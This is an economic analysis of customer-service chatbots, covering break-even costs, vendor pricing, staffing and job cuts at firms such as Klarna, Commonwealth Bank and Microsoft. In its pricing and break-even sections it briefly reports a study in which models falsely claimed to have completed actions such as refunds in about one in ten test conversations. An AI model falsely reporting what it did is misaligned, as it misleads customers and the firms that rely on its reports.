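A bot's answer costs about a dollar, while Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) gives $13.50 as the median cost of a contact with a representative. But a firm that keeps people ready to take over from its bot has to pay for both, as well as for the bot's mistakes and for connecting, testing and maintaining it. A good bot usually still saves money at American labour prices, but it may not at Philippine prices.

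### The break-even for one contact

Let

- c_b be the cost of the bot's attempt
- c_h be the cost of a contact that a representative handles from the start
- u be the share of contacts that the bot hands over
- d be the extra cost of a contact after the bot has failed, for example because the customer has to repeat everything
- e be the share of contacts with a silent error, which nobody notices at the time
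- L be the average loss from such an error

Trying the bot first saves money if

c_b + u(c_h + d) + eL < c_h

In an invented example, a bot costs $1 per contact and a representative costs $6. The bot hands over 35% of contacts, each failed attempt adds $2, and each silent error costs $60. The bot and the handovers then cost $3.80 per contact. If 2% of contacts contain a silent error, the total is $5.00, and the firm saves $1 per contact. At 5%, the total is $6.80, and the firm would do better without the bot. The firm breaks even at an error rate of about 3.7%.

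The formula slightly understates the cost of using a bot because it assumes every contact costs the same, when bots tend to hand over the longer ones. If those cost $8 instead of $6, the total at a 2% error rate rises to $5.70, which eliminates most of the saving.

### What vendors charge

Most vendors charge per resolved contact, per conversation or per minute. The table gives 2026 prices. Fin's price comes from Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help page, and HubSpot's comes from Sacra's *Bundling Compresses Standalone AI Pricing*. The prices for Zendesk, Salesforce and Freshworks come from *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison* by Intercom, which competes with them. The per-minute prices come from AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer Pricing* and from ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and voice bots.

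| Product | Price | What the firm pays for |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | $0.50 | Each resolved conversation |
| Intercom's Fin | $0.99 | Each resolved chat or email, and some handovers |
| Zendesk | about $1.20 to $2.00 | Each resolution that a language model has checked, beyond a free allowance |
| Salesforce | $2.00, or about $0.10 per action | Each conversation, resolved or not, or each step the bot takes |
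| Freshworks | $0.10 | Each session, resolved or not |
| Amazon Connect | $0.038 a minute, plus phone charges | All voice time |
| ElevenLabs | $0.08 a minute | All voice time |

To compare these prices, a firm has to divide any per-attempt charge by the share of attempts that succeed. At $2 per conversation and a 60% resolution rate, each resolved contact costs $3.33. A five-minute call at ElevenLabs' rate costs $0.40, or $0.80 per resolved call if half the calls succeed. ElevenLabs also charges double for calls above a customer's limit on simultaneous calls, so a sudden rush costs more with a bot too.

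Some prices leave out other software that the firm needs. Intercom puts the Salesforce licence that the bot requires at $175 or more per user per month. This adds to the cost of the bot only if the firm wouldn't have the licence otherwise.

### What counts as a resolution

Paying per resolution moves some of the risk of failure to the vendor, but the vendor defines what counts as a resolution. Sher confirms that under Intercom's definition, the firm pays even when a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, so a phone call from someone who gave up on the chat would not cancel it. The firm pays nothing if Fin's last message was a question and the customer never replied.

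The rule for phone calls is looser. Intercom counts a voice outcome when the call ends, provided the caller asked a question and received at least one answer. Since March 2026 it has also charged $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the firm designed to end with a handoff to a person. Having Fin collect a customer's details before the handoff may well be worth the charge, but the firm pays for both the bot and the representative on the same contact.

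Zendesk introduced a stricter test in May 2026. It waits 72 hours and, if the customer has not followed up, uses a language model to check the conversation for whether the bot dealt with the request. The firm pays only if the conversation passes. This should prevent firms from being charged for many of the customers who gave up. The test is less likely to catch a bot that falsely says it has issued a refund, because the language models in Advani's study were poor at spotting such claims from a transcript.

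The success rate that Zendesk shows its customers now counts more conversations as resolved than its bills do. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* explains that the automated resolution rate now includes conversations that failed the check, and that firms may see their rate rise. If 300 conversations in 1,000 pass and another 200 end quietly without passing, the reported rate rises from 30% to 50% even though the bot hasn't changed. A manager who uses the higher figure in the break-even formula will underestimate u.

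### What a representative costs

The median American customer-service representative earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and $17.68 in business support services, the industry group that includes call centres. Employers also pay for supervisors, equipment and idle time. Outsourcing companies' prices cover most of these costs. *The 2026 BPO Data Most Companies Are Missing When They Benchmark Costs*, from a broker of such services, lists $29 to $50 an hour for the United States and Canada, $13 to $22 for nearby countries, and $9 to $20 for Asia and the Pacific. *How Much Do Call Centers in the Philippines Charge?* (Ellspermann, 2026) gives $8 to $18 for English-speaking representatives there. That is close to the range for Asia and the Pacific, though both sources sell outsourcing.

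If a contact takes 6 minutes and representatives are busy for 48 minutes of each paid hour, each representative handles eight contacts an hour. A contact then costs $5.00 at $40 an hour and about $1.63 at $13, the middle of the Philippine range. At the bottom of that range it costs $1.00, almost exactly the price of a resolution by Fin.

These figures are far below Gartner's median of $13.50, which covers phone, chat and email. Part of the difference probably comes from longer contacts and from overheads that an outsourcer's hourly rate leaves out. The higher figure can overstate the savings from automation, because a bot that handles a third of the contacts does not cut spending on managers, offices and software by a third.

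### The break-even with real prices

Published figures can replace most of the invented ones. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves and, by its count, Fin resolves an average of 76% of conversations. That makes c_b about $0.75 per contact and u 24%. Gartner (2023) found that a smooth move from self-service to a representative saves the representative an average of 4 minutes, because the customer doesn't have to repeat information. A cold handover should therefore add about 4 minutes, which makes d about two-thirds of the cost of a 6-minute contact.

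No comparable figures exist for silent errors, and their cost depends on the business. A wrong answer about opening hours costs almost nothing, while one from Air Canada's bot cost the airline C$650.88 in damages. The last column of the next table therefore keeps the invented loss of $60 and shows how many errors the firm could tolerate.

| Labour price | Representative only | Bot first, before errors | Saving, before errors | Highest error rate at which the bot pays |
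|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's median | $13.50 | $6.15 | $7.35 | 12% |
| US outsourcer, $40 an hour | $5.00 | $2.75 | $2.25 | 3.7% |
| Philippine outsourcer, $13 an hour | $1.63 | $1.40 | $0.22 | 0.4% |

The same bot can be clearly worth buying for one firm but not for another. In the Philippine case, one $60 mistake in every 270 contacts wipes out the saving. In Advani's study, the models falsely claimed to have done something in about one in ten airline or retail conversations. Those test tasks were difficult, but a bot that made false claims to real customers at the same rate, with each one costing $60, would save money only in the first row.

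Intercom's 76% also includes customers who left without confirming that they had been helped. In the earlier example of 1,000 callers, 15% of those the bot contained rang back about the same problem. If the same share of Fin's resolved contacts come back to a representative, u rises from 24% to about 35%. The US outsourcer's client then still saves $1.30 per contact before errors, but the Philippine client loses 9 cents.

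This is a strong reason to expect slower automation in low-wage countries, and it fits the growth of Philippine call centres in 2025. It doesn't explain why American firms have kept their in-house staff, because the price of the bot is a small part of the problem for those firms.

### Whether bots will get more expensive

Gartner (2026) predicts that a resolution by generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore representatives cost. It says this will happen because data centres are becoming more expensive, vendors will stop selling below cost to win customers, and firms will give bots harder requests that take more computation. Clark, in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, also attributes the cost to the surrounding software, such as the systems that retrieve documents and control what the bot may do. *Gartner's AI Cost Prediction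 Is Wrong*, a vendor's article, attributes the cost to usage-based pricing instead, because firms use much more than they expect.

At $3 per resolution, the bot would still save the US outsourcer's client $0.72 per contact before accounting for errors, but the Philippine outsourcer's client would pay $2.93 per contact, up from $1.63. Some firms may already pay this much, since $2 per conversation works out to more than $3 per resolution if the bot resolves fewer than two-thirds of conversations.

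The $3 forecast looks too high for ordinary questions, though. Fin's price would have to triple in four years while competitors such as HubSpot sell resolutions for half Fin's current price. The forecast is more plausible for a disputed transaction that takes the bot dozens of steps, but a representative would also need much longer than 6 minutes to handle one.

### Costs that come before the first call

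A bot that changes bookings needs a connection to the booking system, and one that issues refunds needs the payment system too. Forrester's *Why AI Isn't The Silver Bullet For Customer Service* describes call centres whose old and new tools don't communicate well and often duplicate one another. Bots connected to these tools can get inconsistent data and stop partway through a procedure.

Intercom quotes estimates of $50,000 to $150,000 to set up Salesforce's bot, plus $10,000 to $25,000 a month for consultants. It says a company can set up Intercom's own bot, Fin, in under an hour. That is believable for a bot that answers from existing help pages, but much less so for one that has to move money through a twenty-year-old billing system. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, sends its own staff to connect its bot to each client's customer records, billing and other business software, according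 to Sacra's *Sierra Becomes Primary Voice Channel*. Intercom estimates that this takes three to seven months.

A company also has to make its documents consistent. The invented bank in τ-Knowledge has 698 documents. If an employee needed an hour to check each one against the others, the job would take more than 17 working weeks. Software can help find pages that contradict each other, but somebody with authority has to decide which one is right.

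Running tests is cheap by comparison. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer*, a simulated test call costs $0.048 a minute, so 500 three-minute calls cost $72. A firm could easily afford to repeat them after every policy change. Paying people to write the test questions and work out the correct answers costs more, and they have to revise both whenever a fare rule or tax threshold changes.

Live contacts need checking too, and finding a rare mistake can take a sample of about 3,000. Checking that many at 5 minutes each costs about $5,400 at the median American wage. A monthly check adds 5 cents to the cost of each contact for a firm with 100,000 contacts a month, and $1.08 for a firm with 5,000, which is more than Fin charges for a resolution.

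Some organisations save this money and then can't tell whether their bot works. MeriTalk reports that the IRS spent about $7.2 million on its chatbot and live chat for people who owe tax. Auditors at TIGTA (2026) found that the agency had expanded the chat programme without any performance measures. In June 2025 they had already warned the IRS that the chatbot had broken links and gave insufficient answers, and that people using the Spanish version could not type in questions. TIGTA still lists its recommendation to fix these problems as open.

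### Why large firms and common requests come first

Fixed costs matter less when they are spread over more contacts. A firm that pays $100,000 to set up a bot and $10,000 a month to consultants spends $220,000 in the first year. If it uses an American outsourcer and 1% of contacts contain an error that costs $60, the bot saves $1.65 per contact, so the firm needs about 133,000 contacts to recover its costs within a year. With the Philippine outsourcer and no errors, it would need almost a million.

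The same calculation applies to each type of request. Suppose connecting the systems, writing the procedure and testing it cost $20,000 for each new type. At $1.65 per contact, a type needs about 12,000 contacts a year to cover that cost. That is 1.2% of contacts at a firm that handles a million a year, but 24% at a firm that handles 50,000. The larger firm may automate dozens of types of request and the smaller one perhaps one or two, although they can buy the same model at a similar price.

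Engineers at BlackBeltHelp, the service company that Dada and colleagues interviewed, train their bots on the most frequent questions first and then move on to rarer ones. Dada and colleagues represent the cost of reaching a success rate p as

cost = a(100p)^b

where a sets the general level of cost and b, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply it rises. If b is 2, a bot that solves 90% of requests costs 2.25 times as much to develop as one that solves 60%. If b is 3, it costs 3.4 times as much. The steep rise reflects the long tail of unusual requests, each of which needs its own work and brings in few contacts. Modern language models have probably flattened the curve for questions that a bot can answer from documents. They have done less for requests that need a new connection to an old system.

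Small firms can avoid much of the fixed cost if they use the same software. Thousands of online shops run on Shopify, so a vendor can build one connection to it and sell it to all of them. Gorgias does this and charges about $0.90 to $1.27 per resolution, according to Intercom, though each resolution also counts against the shop's support-ticket allowance. Intercom says Gorgias automates 26% to 56% of requests in practice. A small shop with standard software may therefore be easier to automate than a medium-sized insurer with its own system.

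### Half the calls, a third of the staff

A lower cost per contact saves the firm money only if it needs fewer paid staff hours. The size of that reduction depends on how many minutes of staff time the bot saves and how many spare staff the firm needs to keep queues short.

Call-centre planners start from the load, R, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the average length of a call in hours. A centre with 1,000 six-minute calls an hour has a load of 100, enough to keep 100 people talking without a break. It needs more than 100 people, because calls arrive at random. The number of callers who want to talk at the same moment varies around R by roughly √R. A common rule of thumb is therefore to schedule

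R + √R

people, which is 110 for a load of 100. At this level, about 22% of callers have to wait at all.

Now suppose a bot resolves half of the calls, mostly the shorter ones, and so removes only 35% of the minutes. Representatives then get 500 calls an hour, averaging 7.8 minutes each. The load is 65, and the firm needs 65 + √65, or about 73 people. Resolving half of the calls therefore lets it cut the team by only 34%.

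The number of spare staff falls from 10 to 8, a smaller percentage drop than the 35% cut in load. This hardly matters in a large centre. But on a night shift with a load of 1, the rule gives two people, and after the same 35% cut it gives 1.46, which the firm has to round up to two.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, had a less favourable mix of calls, since a 22% fall in answered calls reduced its advisers' time on the phone by only 6%. The National Audit Office reports that staff numbers in HMRC's largest customer service directorate, personal tax, fell by 4% between 2019–20 and 2023–24. Callers who got through waited an average of nearly 23 minutes in 2023–24, up from five in 2018–19, so even after this small cut HMRC had too few people for the remaining work.

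Rules that guarantee access to a person could also push staffing back up. Gartner predicts that these rules will increase the number of contacts representatives handle by 30% by 2028. In the example, that increase would bring the team from 73 to about 94. The forecast seems high for firms whose bots work well, because their customers have less reason to ask for a person.

### Cheaper contact can mean more contact

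When asking questions becomes easier, people may ask more of them, which economists call induced demand. Gartner found that the more channels a company runs, the more contacts its customers make. Foster and McIntosh, two Gartner analysts, add that companies that followed the usual strategy of adding and connecting channels ended up with higher costs and no fewer live contacts. This is only moderate evidence that adding channels causes more contacts, because companies with complicated products may have more of both anyway.

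HMRC cut staff because it expected automation to reduce calls. It introduced automated telephony and paperless tax returns in 2013–14, but demand for phone advice did not fall. HMRC still released 5,600 personal-tax staff in 2014–15 to stay within its budget. PoliticsHome, summarising the National Audit Office's findings, reports that the share of call attempts HMRC handled fell to 71%, and that HMRC believed it had been too optimistic. The plan depended on automation reducing demand, so it went wrong even without an increase in demand.

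Extra demand would have to be large to cancel the savings of a firm with expensive staff. With the American outsourcer and a 1% error rate, the bot route costs $3.35 per contact and a representative costs $5.00, so contacts could grow by 49% before the firm paid more than it did without the bot. With the Philippine outsourcer and no errors, 16% growth would cancel the savings. Extra demand would affect staffing before it cancelled the savings. If contacts rise by 20% and the new ones are similar to the old, the team in the staffing example shrinks from 110 to 87 instead of 73.

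However, the additional contacts may differ from the old ones. People who wouldn't have queued for twenty minutes are likely to bring small questions, which a bot can answer for a dollar. Some of them would otherwise have gone without help they needed, and a public service might reasonably see helping them as a benefit, even though it adds to the bill.

A firm may also automate calls that it could prevent. HMRC estimates that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 came from its own failures and delays, customers checking on progress, or customers' errors. A bot could tell a taxpayer that a refund is late, but sending the refund on time would save HMRC the cost of the call and the taxpayer the trouble of making it. When automation makes calls cheaper to answer, a firm is under less pressure to prevent them.

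### Calls that bring in money

The calculation so far leaves out the revenue that a call can bring in or keep. Some callers are deciding whether to cancel a subscription, and others would buy something if a representative suggested it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that representatives may help generate sales and that solving problems contributes to customers' loyalty, but it doesn't put a value on either.

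Intercom's prices suggest how much more a sales contact can be worth than a support contact. It charges $0.99 when Fin resolves a support question and $9.99 when Fin identifies a promising buyer and passes them on as the firm has instructed. Firms wouldn't pay ten times as much unless they expected such contacts to bring in revenue. But Fin is a bot doing part of the selling, so potential revenue isn't always a reason to use a representative.

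Even a small effect on loyalty could outweigh the saving. Suppose one caller in 50 is thinking of leaving, and a quarter of these would stay if they spoke to a representative but leave if they spoke to the bot. If each is worth $200 in profit, sending all calls to the bot costs the firm an average of $1.00 per call, more than half of the $1.65 it saves by replacing American outsourced labour. A firm can reduce this loss by sending anyone who mentions cancelling to a person, but this misses callers who don't mention it.

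Customer service is also a small part of most companies' spending. Gartner puts the median at 0.7% of revenue. A firm that cut this by 34% would save about 0.24% of revenue. If it earns 30 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales, losing 0.8% of its sales would cancel the saving. An executive could easily conclude that the saving is too small to justify putting sales at risk. The same figures are also a reason to spend more on service, and Gartner predicts that by 2030 one in ten Fortune 500 firms will double its customer service budget to offer more personal, AI-based service.

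### What cheaper models would change

A cheaper model directly lowers c_b. If Fin were free, the client of the American outsourcer would save $3.00 per contact instead of $2.25, before counting errors. Halving the share of contacts that the bot hands over, from 24% to 12%, would raise the saving slightly more, to $3.13. For the Philippine client, a free bot would raise the saving from $0.22 to $0.98. Lower prices therefore matter most where labour is cheap, and better performance becomes more important as labour costs rise.

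Cheaper models should also reduce silent errors, because a firm can afford to have a second model check each refund before the bot issues it, or to run all its test calls every night. Developers can also build a bot's conversations in a small fraction of the time they once needed, according to Forrester. If models can also write and test the connections to old systems, the fixed costs of setting up a bot will fall further, making automation worthwhile for rarer requests and smaller firms.

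Other costs hardly depend on the price of a model. A bank still has to decide which policy applies when two documents conflict, and who can authorize software to move customers' money. A wrong answer about a non-refundable ticket costs the same whether the bot produced it for a dollar or a cent. The firm also has to staff the calls that the bot hands over. It needs fewer people if the bot resolves more calls, but not if the bot only becomes cheaper to run.

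## What happened at firms that automated support

A few large firms have cut thousands of support jobs while introducing bots. Microsoft's support workforce has reportedly shrunk by about 10,000 people, and the software company Salesforce says it cut 4,000 support roles. The best-known reversals are smaller than their reputation suggests. Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) withdrew 45 job cuts in 2025 but has since let hundreds of contractors go, and the payments company Klarna started hiring people again while keeping its bot.

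Almost all of these figures come from the firms themselves or from anonymous insiders, and none of the job figures has a comparison group. Controlled studies cover smaller changes, but they are a better guide to how much of the saving comes from AI.

### Klarna's bot stayed when people came back

The Swedish company Klarna launched a bot based on OpenAI's models in early 2024. On 27 February, after one month, it announced that the bot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna also said that the bot was doing the work of 700 full-time representatives, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers now finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected the bot to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* reproduces the announcement.

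Klarna's two-thirds figure includes every contact the bot handled, whether or not it resolved them. Its estimate of 700 refers to equivalent jobs, not dismissals. For 700 people to hold 2.3 million conversations in a month, each would have to finish about 20 an hour. At 11 minutes per chat, each would need almost four chats open at once. If representatives could manage only two at once, the same work would take about 1,300 people. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many chats a representative can handle at once, which the announcement doesn't state.

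Of these figures, the drop in repeat inquiries comes closest to measuring how many problems were resolved. But a bot that takes the easier two-thirds of questions will have fewer repeats than the representatives even if it is no better at resolving them. In T-Tech's trial, which compared similar customers, repeat contacts were only about 7% lower with the language-model bot than with the scripted one.

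By mid-2025 Klarna was bringing back human customer-service representatives. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people would provide a VIP service while the chatbot answered the easy questions, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The company recruited some of the new representatives from among its customers, who already knew the product and could log in when Klarna needed them.

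Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna's bot couldn't handle complicated questions. She also said Klarna had laid off representatives who knew the company well. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction after the launch. Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide a few customers' bad experiences. If ratings on a five-point scale fell by two points in 5% of chats, the average would drop by only 0.1, and slightly faster answers for everyone else could offset that.

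Klarna returned to hiring even as its bot did more work. In November 2025, Klarna said the bot was doing the work of 853 full-time representatives and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). That was 22% more work than in February 2024. But Klarna's business was growing quickly, with payment volume up 32% in the last quarter of 2025, so the bot may not have been handling a larger share of contacts.

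Klarna also reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022. This figure is a poor measure of the bot's effect because it covers every department and starts more than a year before the bot's launch. A company's headcount also normally leaves out outsourced representatives.

Klarna's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 provide a check that doesn't rely on counting conversations. Customer service and operations cost $58 million, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Over the same year, payment volume grew by 18% and the number of active customers by 8%, so the cost fell by about 4% per dollar of payments but rose by about 5% per customer.

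The rise in these costs suggests that most of the saving came early. It doesn't show that the bot is failing, because the costs include operations other than customer service. If the $60 million was a yearly saving, the bot cut the 2025 bill by a little under a quarter, from what would have been roughly $264 million. That is much less than two-thirds, as one would expect if the bot takes the shorter chats and people handle the rest.

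### One bank, two outcomes

One set of job cuts failed at Commonwealth Bank and another went ahead within a year. In June 2025 the bank put a voice bot on its main enquiries line. The next month it announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them because of the bot, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported.

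A drop of 2,000 calls a week is tiny for this bank, whose contact centre was taking 50,000 calls a day. If each call took a representative 6 minutes, and representatives were busy for 48 minutes of each paid hour, the drop would have removed the work of about seven full-time representatives. To remove the work of 45, the bot would also have had to shorten the remaining calls by about 15 seconds on average, for example by asking for details before a representative picked up. That is possible, but the bank cited the number of calls to justify the job cuts.

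Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing. The union's *WIN* says the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, after the bank refused to be open about its call volumes.

In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The staff could keep their jobs, move to another role at the bank or leave with a payment. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

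The 45 jobs were about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff, so a 2% rise in calls would have been enough to make them necessary again. Brunskill's *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI* cites a news report that the bot had increased the number of calls. Neither the bank's statement nor the union's account includes that claim. The case is good evidence that the bank cut jobs before it knew how many calls it would get, but weak evidence that the bot handled calls badly.

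The bank's chat service developed differently. In November 2024 the bank launched a language-model chatbot, which it then built into a larger system with Microsoft. According to Microsoft, the system identifies what a customer wants and routes the request accordingly. Simple questions go to a conversational bot, and questions about the bank's public information go to a bot that searches the bank's documents. Fraud disputes follow fixed steps. If a customer's language suggests they are vulnerable, a representative takes over and receives the full context.

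By the bank's own count, 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. Information Age later described this as almost nine in ten customer conversations, which is too broad because the figure covers only self-service messages. It leaves out phone calls and may leave out customers who went straight to a person. At 50,000 a day, calls would make up between half and three-quarters of the just over two million conversations the system handles each month.

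In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people who answered the bank's chats had lost their jobs. Many were contractors near Johannesburg who worked for Nutun, a South African outsourcing company. Current and former Nutun staff said AI was doing a growing share of their work, and an insider estimated that the bank was saving tens of millions of dollars a year. The bank replied that it had added more than 140 roles in its Australian call centres over the previous six months, three times as many as it had tried to cut a year earlier.

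Offshore staff lost their jobs first, even though a bot saves less when labour is cheap. One reason is that the bank had already paid to build the system for its Australian customers, and extending it to another chat costs little. The bank had also just learned that dismissing employees at home is harder than scaling back a contract with an outsourcer.

In May, the bank's chief executive had written in *The AI future Australia chooses to build* (Comyn, 2026) that smaller teams would do some of the bank's work. Comyn also warned that companies that cut staff first, to force faster change, can weaken their own capability. That fairly describes the risk the bank took with its 45 representatives.

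### Larger cuts at Microsoft and Salesforce

The largest reported reduction is at Microsoft, which uses and sells customer-service AI. Its support workforce, including contractors, has fallen from about 50,000 to 40,000 "in recent years", according to an anonymous source in a July 2026 Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *'AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun'*.

Microsoft's own figures measure money saved. In July, Allwork.Space (2025) carried a report that AI had saved Microsoft more than $500 million in its call centres the year before, and that the company had begun using AI to deal with smaller customers. In April 2026 Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's sales and service operations, put the saving at about $750 million a year. He said Microsoft could now use AI to fix a child's Xbox problem in the middle of the night, but that more complex problems still needed people.

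The two sets of figures are roughly consistent. If the whole $750 million came from cutting 10,000 jobs, each job would have cost $75,000 a year. That is close to the cost of an outsourced American representative at $40 an hour, but almost three times the cost of one in the Philippines. Unless most of the lost jobs were in expensive countries, the saving must include something else, such as the pay of people Microsoft would otherwise have hired as its business grew. It probably also includes time saved by representatives who use AI while answering customers.

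A fall of a fifth is still far more than a bad quarter or a short hiring freeze would cause. Microsoft also has an advantage over a bank, because many of its customers can tell at once whether the bot has fixed their problem.

Salesforce, which also sells service bots, gives less detail. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut 4,000 customer-service roles because, as Rogelberg quotes him, "I need less heads". Benioff has a commercial interest in promoting the bots, and the figure alone doesn't show whether the people in those roles left the company or moved to other work, or how many contacts the bot resolved in their place.

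### Uber cut first, to prepare for AI

In July 2026 Uber cut 10% of its community operations team, which handles customer support. It was the first time the company had directly linked job cuts to its AI strategy, according to IANS's *Uber cuts 10% customer service jobs in AI shift* (2026). Many headlines, including Moon's *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (2026), presented AI as the replacement for the people who left.

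Uber's own explanation, given in an internal message, was that the team's structure had become too fragmented for the company to make full use of new AI. A spokesperson said the changes would "simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI", as UC Today's *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (2026) reported. Uber also told the team's remote workers to move to its main offices, which could lead more of them to leave.

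Uber sends customers who ask for help in its app to a chatbot, so the bot may already have taken over some of the work. But the internal message describes a reorganisation that would make it easier to use AI later, and a percentage of jobs isn't enough to tell whether a bot was already doing the work of the people who left. Data on the share of contacts the bot resolved before and after July, and on whether customers now wait longer for a person, would help.

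In October, Uber gave more than 30,000 employees access to an AI assistant, weeks after it announced 3,300 job cuts. Tech Times UK's *Uber Rolls Out ChatGPT Work to More Than 30,000 Employees* (2026) reports that the company said there was no evidence of a link between the two. The 3,300 figure covers the whole company, so it is weak evidence of what has happened in support since July.

Bloomberg's report also covered Hyatt, which cut 30% of its in-house support staff for the Americas in 2025. The hotel group uses AI to change reservations and send receipts, and the head of its AI work said lower support costs were "clearly a driver". However, a spokesperson told UC Today that the job cuts had nothing to do with AI. Firms have reasons to claim or deny such a link, and in-house numbers can also fall when a firm outsources the work.

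### What each figure counts

| Firm and date | Figure | What it counts | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, February 2024 | Two-thirds of chats | Contacts the bot handled | Klarna |
| Klarna, November 2025 | 853 full-time representatives | Equivalent jobs | Klarna |
| CBA, July 2025 | 2,000 fewer calls a week | Contacts | The bank, though its union said calls were rising |
| CBA, May 2026 | 84.6% of self-service messages | Resolved contacts, by the bank's definition | The bank |
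| CBA, July 2026 | Hundreds of chat workers | Jobs, many of them contractors' | Anonymous insiders, via Bloomberg |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | $750 million a year | Costs | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | 50,000 down to 40,000 | Jobs, including contractors' | An anonymous insider, via Bloomberg |
| Salesforce, September 2025 | 4,000 roles | Jobs | Its chief executive |
| Uber, July 2026 | 10% of the support team | Jobs | Uber |

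None of these figures measures minutes of staff time. Klarna's drop from 11 minutes to 2 is in the customer's time. Without data on staff time, an outsider can't tell whether a firm cut jobs because the bot had reduced the work or because managers expected it to.

### A random comparison at Microsoft

Microsoft tested the effect of a language model more carefully, though on a small scale and with its own employees. Peng, Swiatek and colleagues (2023), in *AI Revolution on Chat Bot*, worked with a support team that helped the company's software developers with login and access problems. Developers normally used a scripted bot that led them through menus to a document that might help. The new bot used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to answer questions in ordinary language, using the same documents.

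From May to October, the researchers randomly assigned each session to one of the bots. Developers who weren't satisfied could escalate the problem to an engineer. They did so in 99 of the 578 sessions with the scripted bot (17.1%) and 66 of the 835 with the language model (7.9%). The language model cut the escalation rate by about 54%. T-Tech later saw a similar fall, of almost half, among its customers.

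One weakness is that the same developer could get both bots, perhaps for the same problem. To check whether this mattered, Peng and colleagues looked only at first sessions from the last month of the trial. The gap was even wider, at 20.4% against 6.3%, though it is based on only 31 escalations. GPT-4 did no better than the much cheaper GPT-3.5, but the numbers were again too small to rule out a modest difference.

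The trial counted escalations, not resolutions, so the comparison is fair only if developers gave up equally often with both bots. Answering developers' questions about access to Microsoft's systems is also easier than handling a customer's billing dispute, and neither bot could grant the access itself.

The new bot saved engineers only about 13 hours of work in five months. If its users had escalated as often as the others, engineers would have received about 77 more cases, and the team allowed 10 minutes for each. Running costs were trivial, at about 7.5 cents per question to GPT-4, but 13 hours is probably less than the time needed to build the bot, and it is too little to let the team do without an engineer. At a company with a million escalations a year, the same 54% reduction would save 90,000 hours.

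### AI suggestions for representatives

A firm can also give the AI to its representatives and leave them in charge of each contact. In the best-known study of this approach, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of MIT tracked about 5,200 customer-support representatives at a large company. Some of them used an assistant that suggested replies and linked to internal documents. According to Fortune (2024), the representatives with the assistant were 14% more productive, handling more contacts and finishing them faster.

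The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences instead of assigning the assistant at random. It compares the change in people's output after they got the assistant with the change over the same period among people who didn't have it. If the first group went from 2.0 to 2.5 solved problems an hour while the second went from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect of the assistant is 0.3 problems an hour. This allows for changes that affect everyone, such as a simpler product, but the estimate can still be too high if managers gave the assistant first to teams that were about to improve anyway.

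The least experienced and least skilled representatives gained the most, at 34%. If they made up a fifth of the staff, the others gained only 9% on average. A likely reason for the difference is that the assistant passes on what good representatives already know, such as which question to ask first or where to find a particular rule. Beginners may otherwise take months to learn this.

An assistant that helps beginners is particularly valuable in call centres because turnover is so high that a large share of the staff is always new. The benefit may shrink when a firm freezes hiring, since the remaining staff become more experienced.

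Later field experiments have mostly tested bots that deal with customers directly, as at T-Tech, or a mix of the two approaches, as in Alibaba's supervised chats.

### Why assistance can pay when replacement doesn't

Software that assists representatives saves a little time on every contact, while a bot saves all the staff time on the contacts it resolves and none on the others. If a firm gets 1,000 contacts that take representatives an average of 6 minutes each, an assistant that makes the representatives 14% more productive saves about 740 of the 6,000 minutes, or 12%.

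Now suppose the firm uses a bot instead but sends it only one contact in ten, and the bot resolves 60 of those 100. If these short contacts would have taken 4 minutes each, the bot saves 240 minutes, or 4%. It would have to resolve about 185 such contacts to save as much time as the assistant. A bot that resolves 390 saves 1,560 minutes, about twice as much as the assistant. The better choice therefore changes as bots improve, and a firm that chose assistance in 2024 might reasonably choose a bot now.

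Using AI to assist representatives also avoids several difficulties that limit bots. The firm doesn't have to work out in advance which contacts are simple, and nobody has to transfer the customer when the AI can't resolve the problem. The representative already has access to the customer's account and the authority to issue a refund, so the assistant needs neither. If it suggests the wrong rule, a representative who knows the right one can ignore the suggestion. This protection is weakest for beginners, who rely on the assistant most and are least able to spot its mistakes.

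The cost of labour also affects the choice between an assistant and a bot. At $5.00 per contact, the American outsourcer's price in the earlier example, the assistant's 12% saving is worth about 61 cents, well below the $2.25 that a good bot saves before errors. At the Philippine price of $1.63, the assistant saves 20 cents and the bot 22 cents. The assistant's own price would reduce its savings, but where labour is cheap, even a few expensive errors by the bot could easily make the assistant the better choice.

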